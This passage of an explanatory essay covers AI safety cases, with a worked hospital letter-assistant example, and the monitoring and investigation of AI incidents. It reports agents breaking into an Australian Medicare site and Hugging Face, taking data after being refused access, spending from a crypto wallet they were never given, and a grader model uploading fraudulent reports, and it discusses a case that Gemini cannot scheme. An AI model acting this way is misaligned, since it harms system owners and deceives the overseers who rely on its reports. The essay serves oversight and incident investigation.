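- control: it might be able to, but the safeguards around it would stop it
- trustworthiness: it could cause one, but it reliably behaves as intended
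- deference: AI advisers that have earned trust vouch for it

They expected developers to move down this list as models became more powerful. METR relied largely on inability when it judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their safety policies, and the AI Security Institute has started researching them. But in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the method. Most AI safety cases begin when the model is finished. The developer tests it, finds nothing dangerous and concludes that it is safe to release. Aircraft makers also test their planes, but their argument for safety rests mainly on design decisions they made from the start.

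### What a clean test supports

The arithmetic of testing supports this objection. Suppose a hospital tests its letter-drafting assistant on *n* letters and finds no wrong doses. If the true rate of wrong doses is *p*, and the letters are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

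Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small rates ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 letters with no wrong dose, the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. One wrong dose among the 3,000 would raise that limit to about 0.16%.

Testing is useful for common errors but nearly useless for very rare ones. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying non-stop for more than 300 years. Engineers therefore also have to argue from the aircraft's design that such failures are rare enough.

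The letters also have to be independent. If the hospital made its 3,000 letters by rewording the records of 100 patients 30 times each, and the assistant's mistakes depend mostly on the patient, the test provides little more evidence than 100 independent letters would. The limit is then close to 3%.

The limit holds only for the assistant, the users and the kinds of letter in the test. Suppose the test covered only adults, and the hospital then extends the assistant to its children's ward, which sends 10% of all letters. Children's doses often depend on weight, and the assistant gets 2% of them wrong. The overall rate is now at least 0.2%, twice the limit, although the model hasn't changed. Clymer and colleagues call this *distribution shift*.

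Connecting the assistant to a different records system could have the same effect, and so could doctors starting to type their notes in shorthand. A new model has no clean trials. If the hospital reruns only 300 letters after an update, those letters alone support a limit of 1%. Updates are common. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of AI devices for radiology in the United States, which found that 44.9% had received new software versions.

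### A case about a model and a case about a deployment

A developer can test a model before it knows who will use it, but it can't make claims about users it doesn't know, such as doctors. Habli and colleagues therefore distinguish work on what a general-purpose model might do in any setting from work on a system with a known purpose and setting. They want a single argument that connects the two.

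A safety case about a model can be vague about the setting in which the model is used. Google DeepMind published one to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the six outside reviewers who examined it could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls Android, Chrome and Search.

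*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a worked example from the deploying company's perspective, in which RobotCorp uses a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp's safety case covers the agent as the company has configured it, and lists the underlying model among the things the case relies on but does not guarantee. If Google changes the model, RobotCorp knows which part of its argument to revisit.

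*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), published by the University of York, sets out a method for building safety cases. It starts from the claim that a system is sufficiently safe throughout its working life, and splits this into one claim about the conditions its makers designed it for and another about what happens outside them. For the first, the people building the case describe those conditions, identify the hazardous situations that could arise, specify how the system must behave to avoid harm, and trace each requirement through the design to a test. For the second, they show that the system can recognise when it has left those conditions, and that someone has planned what happens next.

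The method covers one system at a time and only the work done before release, so it would not be enough on its own for a clinic that deals with many patients' agents.

### An outline for the hospital

A letter assistant is less autonomous than the robots and vehicles that Hawkins and colleagues mostly have in mind, but the structure still fits. The hospital in this example sends 30,000 discharge letters a year (its numbers are invented). Its main claim is that using version 4 of the assistant to draft letters for adult patients, with a doctor reading each letter before it is sent, will lead to at most five wrong doses a year reaching patients.

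| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant rarely writes a wrong dose | No wrong doses in 3,000 varied test letters | The rate could still be about 0.1%, or 30 letters a year |
| Doctors catch most wrong doses | A trial with planted errors | Doctors may become less careful after some months |
| The assistant refuses letters it was not designed for | It rejected every children's record in a test | Some records may have the wrong age |
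| Staff can manage without it | They wrote letters by hand for an afternoon | The afternoon was a quiet one |

The hazard analysis would add more rows, but the second is probably the weakest. If the assistant wrote 30 wrong doses, the doctors would have to catch at least 25 of them (83%) to meet the target.

Evidence from the Kenyan clinics that later ran the large trial of AI advice suggests that clinicians often fail to filter out harmful recommendations. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had doctors review 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which clinicians had used an earlier version of the tool. The AI made a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 of them. Clinicians kept 42% of these recommendations out of their final notes, but the other 67 were included, fully or partly. No patient came to harm as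 a result, and the advice reduced a risk in the clinician's own notes in 118 consultations, so the tool may well have done more good than harm.

Wrong doses in a letter may be easier to spot than poor advice. But if the hospital's doctors also caught only 42% of them, about 17 of the 30 would reach patients. The hospital could make up for this with more testing, but it would need about 10,400 clean letters to support its claim. A program that rejects doses above a fixed limit would probably be cheaper.

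### Looking for what would defeat the case

People who write a safety case want it to succeed, and tend to notice evidence that supports it. Barrett and colleagues instead did what Leveson recommends and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They listed *defeaters*, meaning facts or flaws in reasoning that would undermine a claim, and wrote three "counter-cases" against the parts of the argument it depended on most.

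Google DeepMind's case relied on the premise that a misaligned model would need to be as good at stealth as the most skilled humans before it could cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for counterexamples and found the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to security software crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The outage suggests that one ordinary-looking change can cause severe harm, and making such a change may take much less skill than the most skilled humans have. However, the outage was an accident, and a model attempting sabotage would still have to get its change past a reviewer.

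The reviewers also judged that the tests only weakly supported the claim that Gemini lacked the relevant abilities in real use. They praised the case for being unusually explicit, but could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

The review took about four person-months of work, split among six people. Few hospitals could spare that much staff time for every AI product. A health service could do a single review of the parts that all its hospitals share, and each hospital could find a reviewer from outside the project to check the claims about its own doctors, wards and records.

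The hospital should decide before launch what would defeat its case. For example, the case might be defeated if the planted-error trial is repeated and doctors catch fewer than 83% of the errors. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends also listing in the case the changes that require new checks or tighter limits on use. For the hospital, these would include a new model, another ward, a different records system and a cut in the time doctors have for each letter. Adding a ward may require only new test letters, but if the model changes, the hospital should also retest its doctors, because the new model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

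A safety case also needs an expiry date. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer who argues that a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities is usually working to give its next model those abilities.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Hawkins and colleagues' method assumes a definition of "sufficiently safe" that somebody else has to supply. Feakins and colleagues explain that in British safety practice, a named *risk owner* decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. The usual test is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the owner must keep reducing it until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth.

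Suppose that each year a pharmacist who checks the riskiest letters costs £60,000 and would prevent two serious overdoses. The hospital should obviously pay. If a second pharmacist would prevent only one more overdose in 50 years, preventing it would cost £3 million, and the hospital could reasonably refuse.

The risk owner is rarely the person at risk. The letter assistant saves doctors' time, but if it makes a mistake, the patient may take the wrong dose. Habli and colleagues would therefore include in the case an argument that the benefits and risks are fairly shared, and would rule out arrangements where one group bears risk without any benefit. I think patients should at least help set the figure of five wrong doses a year, since the hospital has a financial reason to choose a higher figure.

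A catastrophe could harm people who have no connection with the developer. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during a deployment. If ten developers each took an independent risk of that size every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a decade would be nearly 10%. Each developer could stay within its limit while the total risk was far more than most people would accept, which is a good reason for governments to set the limit.

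### What the law asks of deployers

The EU AI Act places duties on organisations that use high-risk AI systems as well as those that supply them. Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system works. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must stop using it and tell the supplier. Public bodies must also assess how most stand-alone high-risk systems would affect people's fundamental rights before first using them.

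These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 but were delayed because the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Software that ranks emergency patients is in the first group, and AI in many medical devices is in the second. A program that only drafts letters may well be in neither.

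The Act does not require deployers to produce a safety case. A hospital could appoint a competent doctor to oversee the AI without knowing how many errors that doctor catches.

England's health service comes closer. Since 2009 it has had separate safety standards for makers of health software and for the organisations that use it, and both sides have to assess the risks. The AI and Digital Regulations Service, which advises on the rules for health technology, says that an NHS organisation may ask for the maker's safety case report. The report includes any precautions the maker has passed on to the user. If the maker of the letter assistant assumes that a doctor will read every letter, the hospital can find this out before deciding to send letters unread.

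According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies currently only have to "have regard to" the standards, though future versions will probably be binding and may also cover suppliers. Focus groups held in 2025 found that the standards did not adequately address AI and that compliance checks were insufficient. A consultation on revising the standards closed in September 2026.

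### Paperwork in place of safety

A safety case can convince people that a system is safe when it isn't. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review found that the people who prepared it had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left about 40% of the hazards they listed unresolved.

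Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a related criticism of safety cases for frontier AI. Greenblatt worries that having to argue for safety distorts how developers think, and would rather they concentrated on gathering evidence about the risk. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does gather such evidence, from the first design decisions until the system is retired, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to the cases AI developers have written so far. They describe fairly what a safety case should be, but the Nimrod safety case also came from an industry that knew the proper method.

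Clymer and colleagues suggest a stronger remedy, in which reviewers consider a "risk case" against the system alongside the safety case for it, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. Neither point shows that the combination would fail. Barrett and colleagues' counter-cases served a similar purpose on a smaller scale and exposed weaknesses that the safety case had left unresolved.

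Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but acknowledge that critics have found little robust evidence that they work, and that industries have adopted them mainly because they seem sensible. A hospital can at least check whether its own safety case has affected any decisions. If writing it did not lead anyone to delay a launch, add a check or leave out a ward, it probably has not made the deployment safer.

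## Monitoring deployed systems and investigating incidents

The hospital's safety case predicts that at most five wrong doses a year will reach patients. Once the letter assistant is in use, the hospital can check this prediction only if someone notices and records the wrong doses. A patient who takes slightly too much of a drug for a week may never find out, and a pharmacist who spots the mistake may correct it without telling the hospital.

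### What to watch

An organisation first has to find out where people are using AI, since some of them won't have asked for permission. In March 2025, a contractor in New South Wales uploaded to ChatGPT the personal details of people in a housing programme for flood victims. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, records that the agency in charge disclosed the upload in October and restricted the use of unapproved AI. A list of the software the agency had bought would not have revealed this use of ChatGPT.

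Tasks change too. Doctors who have a program for drafting letters may start asking it to suggest doses, which the safety case never covered.

The hospital should also track how often doctors override the assistant. If they correct 8% of letters in January and only 2% in June, it should repeat the trial with planted errors to check that they are still reading carefully.

A *near miss* is an error that somebody catches before it does harm, such as a wrong dose that the doctor corrects before signing. If the assistant writes 30 wrong doses a year and doctors catch 25, there are five near misses for every error they miss, so near misses should reveal a weakness sooner. But they can easily go unreported, because correcting a dose takes seconds and filling in a report takes minutes. The software could record them automatically by comparing each draft with the signed letter.

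The people harmed by an AI system are often not its users. The flood victims had not given ChatGPT their details, and a patient has no account with the company that makes the letter assistant. To find out whether its letters have caused harm, the hospital would have to ask patients, for example by telephoning a random sample to check which medicines they are taking.

### Where the evidence comes from

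AI companies publish reports on how people use their products. These reports can cover millions of conversations, but the company chooses the categories, and the conversations don't show what happened as a result. The Medical Republic's *ChatGPT Health rolls out in Australia* quotes an OpenAI figure that 5% of ChatGPT messages concern healthcare, which it equates to 40 million people a day. These figures don't show how many of those people changed their medication.

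Surveys can include people who use several companies' products, or none. But respondents forget, may hide uses their employer hasn't approved, and answer only the questions the sponsor chose to ask. Healthdirect Australia's *An AI health assistant Australians can trust* cites research commissioned by OpenAI in which 55% had used ChatGPT for purposes such as checking symptoms. This is presumably 55% of ChatGPT's users, since only about half of Australian adults use it. A reader who took it to mean 55% of all adults would overestimate the number of people by roughly a factor of two.

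Incident databases describe actual harm, but mostly the kind journalists write about. The OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects cases automatically from news sources. It will probably include a chatbot that insults a celebrity but miss a wrong dose in a discharge letter.

Incidents can also become public months after they happen. The AI Incident Database dates an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government website to 18 June 2026, but the public heard about it only in September. A count of June's incidents made in July would have missed it. Delays like this tend to make the most recent months look safer than they were.

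### A warning on Reddit

People sometimes describe a new problem online before anyone thinks to measure it. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), partly funded by the AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, analysed 137,154 posts on the Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. Software grouped the posts into recurring themes that were not specified in advance.

Most themes suggested that ChatGPT was becoming an ordinary product. People asked fewer basic questions about using it and speculated less about its future. But posts about using it for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both shares began to rise soon after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024.

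Dai and colleagues tested how early someone could have noticed by feeding the posts in date order to a monitoring program that raises an alert when a theme grows significantly. Because an ordinary statistical test repeated every day would eventually raise a false alarm by chance, they used one that keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 10% however long it runs. The earliest alert about therapy came on 29 October 2024, nearly six months before wide public attention came in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it.

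The alert came before the issue drew wide public attention, but four days after The Washington Post had written about AI therapy. Most coverage at the time, however, relied on personal stories. The study measured emotional engagement, which is not the same as dependence, and about a fifth of the posts about therapy were personal accounts of ChatGPT's benefits.

The researchers also benefited from hindsight. They chose to monitor therapy because they knew it had become important, whereas a team in 2024 would have had to pick it out of 64 themes. When the program used only the themes it had learned from the forum's first 16 weeks, it never raised an alert.

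Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and people tend to post about what is new or upsetting. Their posts are therefore a poor guide to how common a use is, but a fairly good guide to what people care about. OpenAI's researchers had estimated that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about companionship and social or emotional topics. But of the complaints that Dai and colleagues identified in the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, at least 30.5% involved emotional engagement.

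### Why a count of incidents can mislead

Suppose a health service extends the letter assistant from a few hospitals to many, with these invented results:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Letters drafted | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Wrong doses that reached patients | 50 | 100 |
| Wrong doses per 10,000 letters | 2.5 | 1.25 |

A newspaper could report that AI errors had doubled, the maker could reply that the error rate had halved, and both would be right. The health service needs the number of errors to know how many patients to look after, and the rate to judge whether the assistant is getting safer.

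The number of letters measures *exposure*, or how many chances there were for something to go wrong. Exposure is harder to measure for AI agents, because an agent that works for ten hours has more chances to do damage than one that works for a minute. Incidents per hour or per action may therefore be more useful than incidents per task.

The average rate can also fall without the assistant becoming any safer for patients who need drugs. This will happen if the hospitals that joined in the second year mostly send letters without prescriptions.

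Reporting habits also affect the figures. If staff report 20% of errors one year and 40% the next, the number of reports doubles even if the number of errors stays the same. A hospital that encourages its staff to report errors can therefore look more dangerous than one that punishes them for doing so.

### Investigating the Medicare breach

A systems-based investigation continues after investigators find a person or machine to blame. They establish what happened, map who directed what, and ask why each decision made sense to the people who made it. That last question helps investigators avoid judging decisions by an outcome the people involved didn't yet know. They then look for information that someone needed but did not get.

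In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody appears to have published a full systems-based investigation of the incident, but enough facts are public to attempt an outline of one.

#### What happened

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then got into the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data. Documents tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises, provide most of these dates:

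| Date in eastern Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the site (it was still 18 June in the United States) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the site |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the site has a weakness |
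| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security bodies have been informed |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

The last date comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, reported that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there had been no "broader compromises" of the country's network. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, describes a wider problem that month. OpenAI has since notified the government of a sixth website.

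#### Who directed what

| Who | What they controlled | What remains unclear in public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's researchers | The agent's task, safeguards and internet access | Who approved live internet access for an agent with fewer safeguards |
| The agent | Which sites it visited and what it did when one refused access | Whether its training had rewarded similar behaviour |
| OpenAI's security team | The review of past activity and the notice to Australia | Whether anyone followed up the email when no reply came |
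| Services Australia | The website and the inbox | Whether its own monitoring recorded anything unusual in June |

#### Why the decisions made sense

OpenAI says it delayed after 12 August because it wanted to complete its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

The reasons given here for the other decisions are partly guesses. Live internet access makes a research task realistic, and removing safeguards lets a developer measure what a model can do. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia had set up for security tips from the public, which is where outsiders are supposed to report weaknesses. Checking that inbox once a day is probably enough for ordinary tips. Staff avoid false alarms by confirming a problem before they alert ministers. Each decision is defensible by itself, but together they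 left the government uninformed for three months.

#### What feedback was missing

OpenAI apparently didn't know about its agent's breach for 54 days, and found it only when it reviewed what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the company has since extended its monitoring to all such traffic and blocked models from the live internet during training and testing.

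OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia. The two organisations seem to have had no channel for urgent reports, so a report of an actual break-in waited in the same inbox as tips from hobbyists. The news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office from within the government.

A phone line staffed at night could have saved most of those nine days, and a rule to send preliminary findings could have saved most of the 29. Better monitoring could have saved up to 54 days and might have stopped the agent while it was still working. If an inquiry had blamed only a misaligned model, OpenAI might have retrained it, but all three gaps would have remained.

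### Investigating systemic incidents

Unlike the Medicare breach, a systemic incident may not involve a single agent, website or date. If a model update made letter assistants slightly worse in 200 hospitals, each hospital might notice one odd dose and treat it as a doctor's slip. Someone would have to combine the hospitals' reports to see that there was an incident to investigate.

Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham won one of the British systemic safety grants for a project on how to investigate such incidents. The project does not appear to have published results yet, but Macrae's earlier work suggests the approach. In a 2022 paper in *Risk Analysis*, Macrae re-examined the Uber crash in Tempe and sorted its causes into five groups: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people knew) and cultural. An investigator who has to consider all five is less likely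 to stop after finding that the driver was distracted. In the Medicare case, the epistemic group would cover the 54 days in which OpenAI had the records of the breach but nobody had recognised it.

In 2014, Macrae and the patient safety researcher Charles Vincent also argued that healthcare needed an independent investigator like aviation's. England set one up in 2017. It now has legal powers to demand evidence and generally has to keep what witnesses tell it confidential, so that they can speak openly. No comparable body exists for AI, though an AI failure in a hospital could fall within the English investigator's remit.

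### What OpenAI chose to publish

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI then began to disclose more of its agents' misbehaviour. In September it published six reports and *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out a voluntary reporting process. By 16 October it had published 19 reports. Forlini found that most of the incidents had happened in May or June and that OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later.

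Some of the reports contain information that no outsider could have obtained. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had denied it access, although it had questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. A second AI model, which was grading the work, marked some of the resulting answers correct. Models learn from their grades, so if a grader doesn't notice cheating, training can make the cheating more likely, as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has argued about the Hugging Face hack.

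In another case, an agent in testing paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that OpenAI had not given it. In its written reasoning, the agent first questioned whether it had permission, then concluded that it could use the wallet because the details were public. It returned to the ethics only later, reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". In the most recent incident, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports on its own findings. A company that relies on AI to detect incidents therefore also has to check that AI's work.

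The disclosures are much less useful for judging how common such behaviour is. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. If OpenAI's review covered two billion runs, 19 incidents would be about one in 100 million, but 20,000 would be one in 100,000. The true rate could be inside or outside that range, depending on what counts as an incident and how many the review missed. The cluster in May and June might reflect worse-behaved agents, more runs or a more thorough search of those months.

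OpenAI decides which cases to publish, when to publish them and which to call "critical". It gave that label to two of the four cases it added in October. It has also notified organisations privately. Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that the company had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity.

Voluntary disclosure also penalises companies that search hard for incidents. At an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI apologised, while Anthropic told the committee that a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026). Nobody can compare the two companies without knowing how many runs each one searched and how well, though Anthropic's agents may well have behaved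 better.

### Lessons from aviation

On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington flew into a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same hill. They reported it to their company, which warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn other airlines.

The US aviation regulator responded with a national scheme for reporting errors, but many pilots did not trust it because the regulator could take away their licences. In 1976, NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over the reports. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

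Airlines must report accidents immediately, and an independent board investigates them and publishes its findings. Aviation uses compulsory reporting for the few events too serious to leave to anyone's discretion, and confidential reporting for the many small errors that investigators would otherwise never hear about.

AI companies are less candid in public reports than they would be in confidential ones, because rivals, customers and lawyers will read the public ones. Public reports are also less dependable than compulsory ones. A confidential scheme for AI could accept reports from a developer's engineers as well as from nurses or benefits officers, and warn every organisation that uses the same model. Its reports would still be a poor measure of how often errors occur, because they depend on who chooses to submit them. NASA gives this warning about its own reports.

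Some of aviation's advantages will be hard to copy. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, so they have a strong reason to report it, while an AI developer is rarely hurt by its product. A plane crash is also impossible to overlook, whereas a patient harmed by a badly drafted letter may not know that AI was involved.

### Legal duties to report

The EU AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules, this duty will have little effect before December 2027. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must already report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

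California has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. They have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. New York has passed a similar law with a 72-hour limit.

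None of these laws would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Nobody was injured, the site does not seem to have stopped working, and the agent was internal. Australia's data breach law applies to organisations that hold personal information, so the victim of a break-in has to report it, not the intruder. The Australian government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

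A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also has a limited effect. If a 15-day rule had covered the breach, and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, Services Australia would have been told by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it was. The 54 days before discovery would still have been legal. A law could shorten that period only by also requiring developers to monitor their agents as they run, because otherwise a company that didn't monitor its agents would have no discoveries to report.
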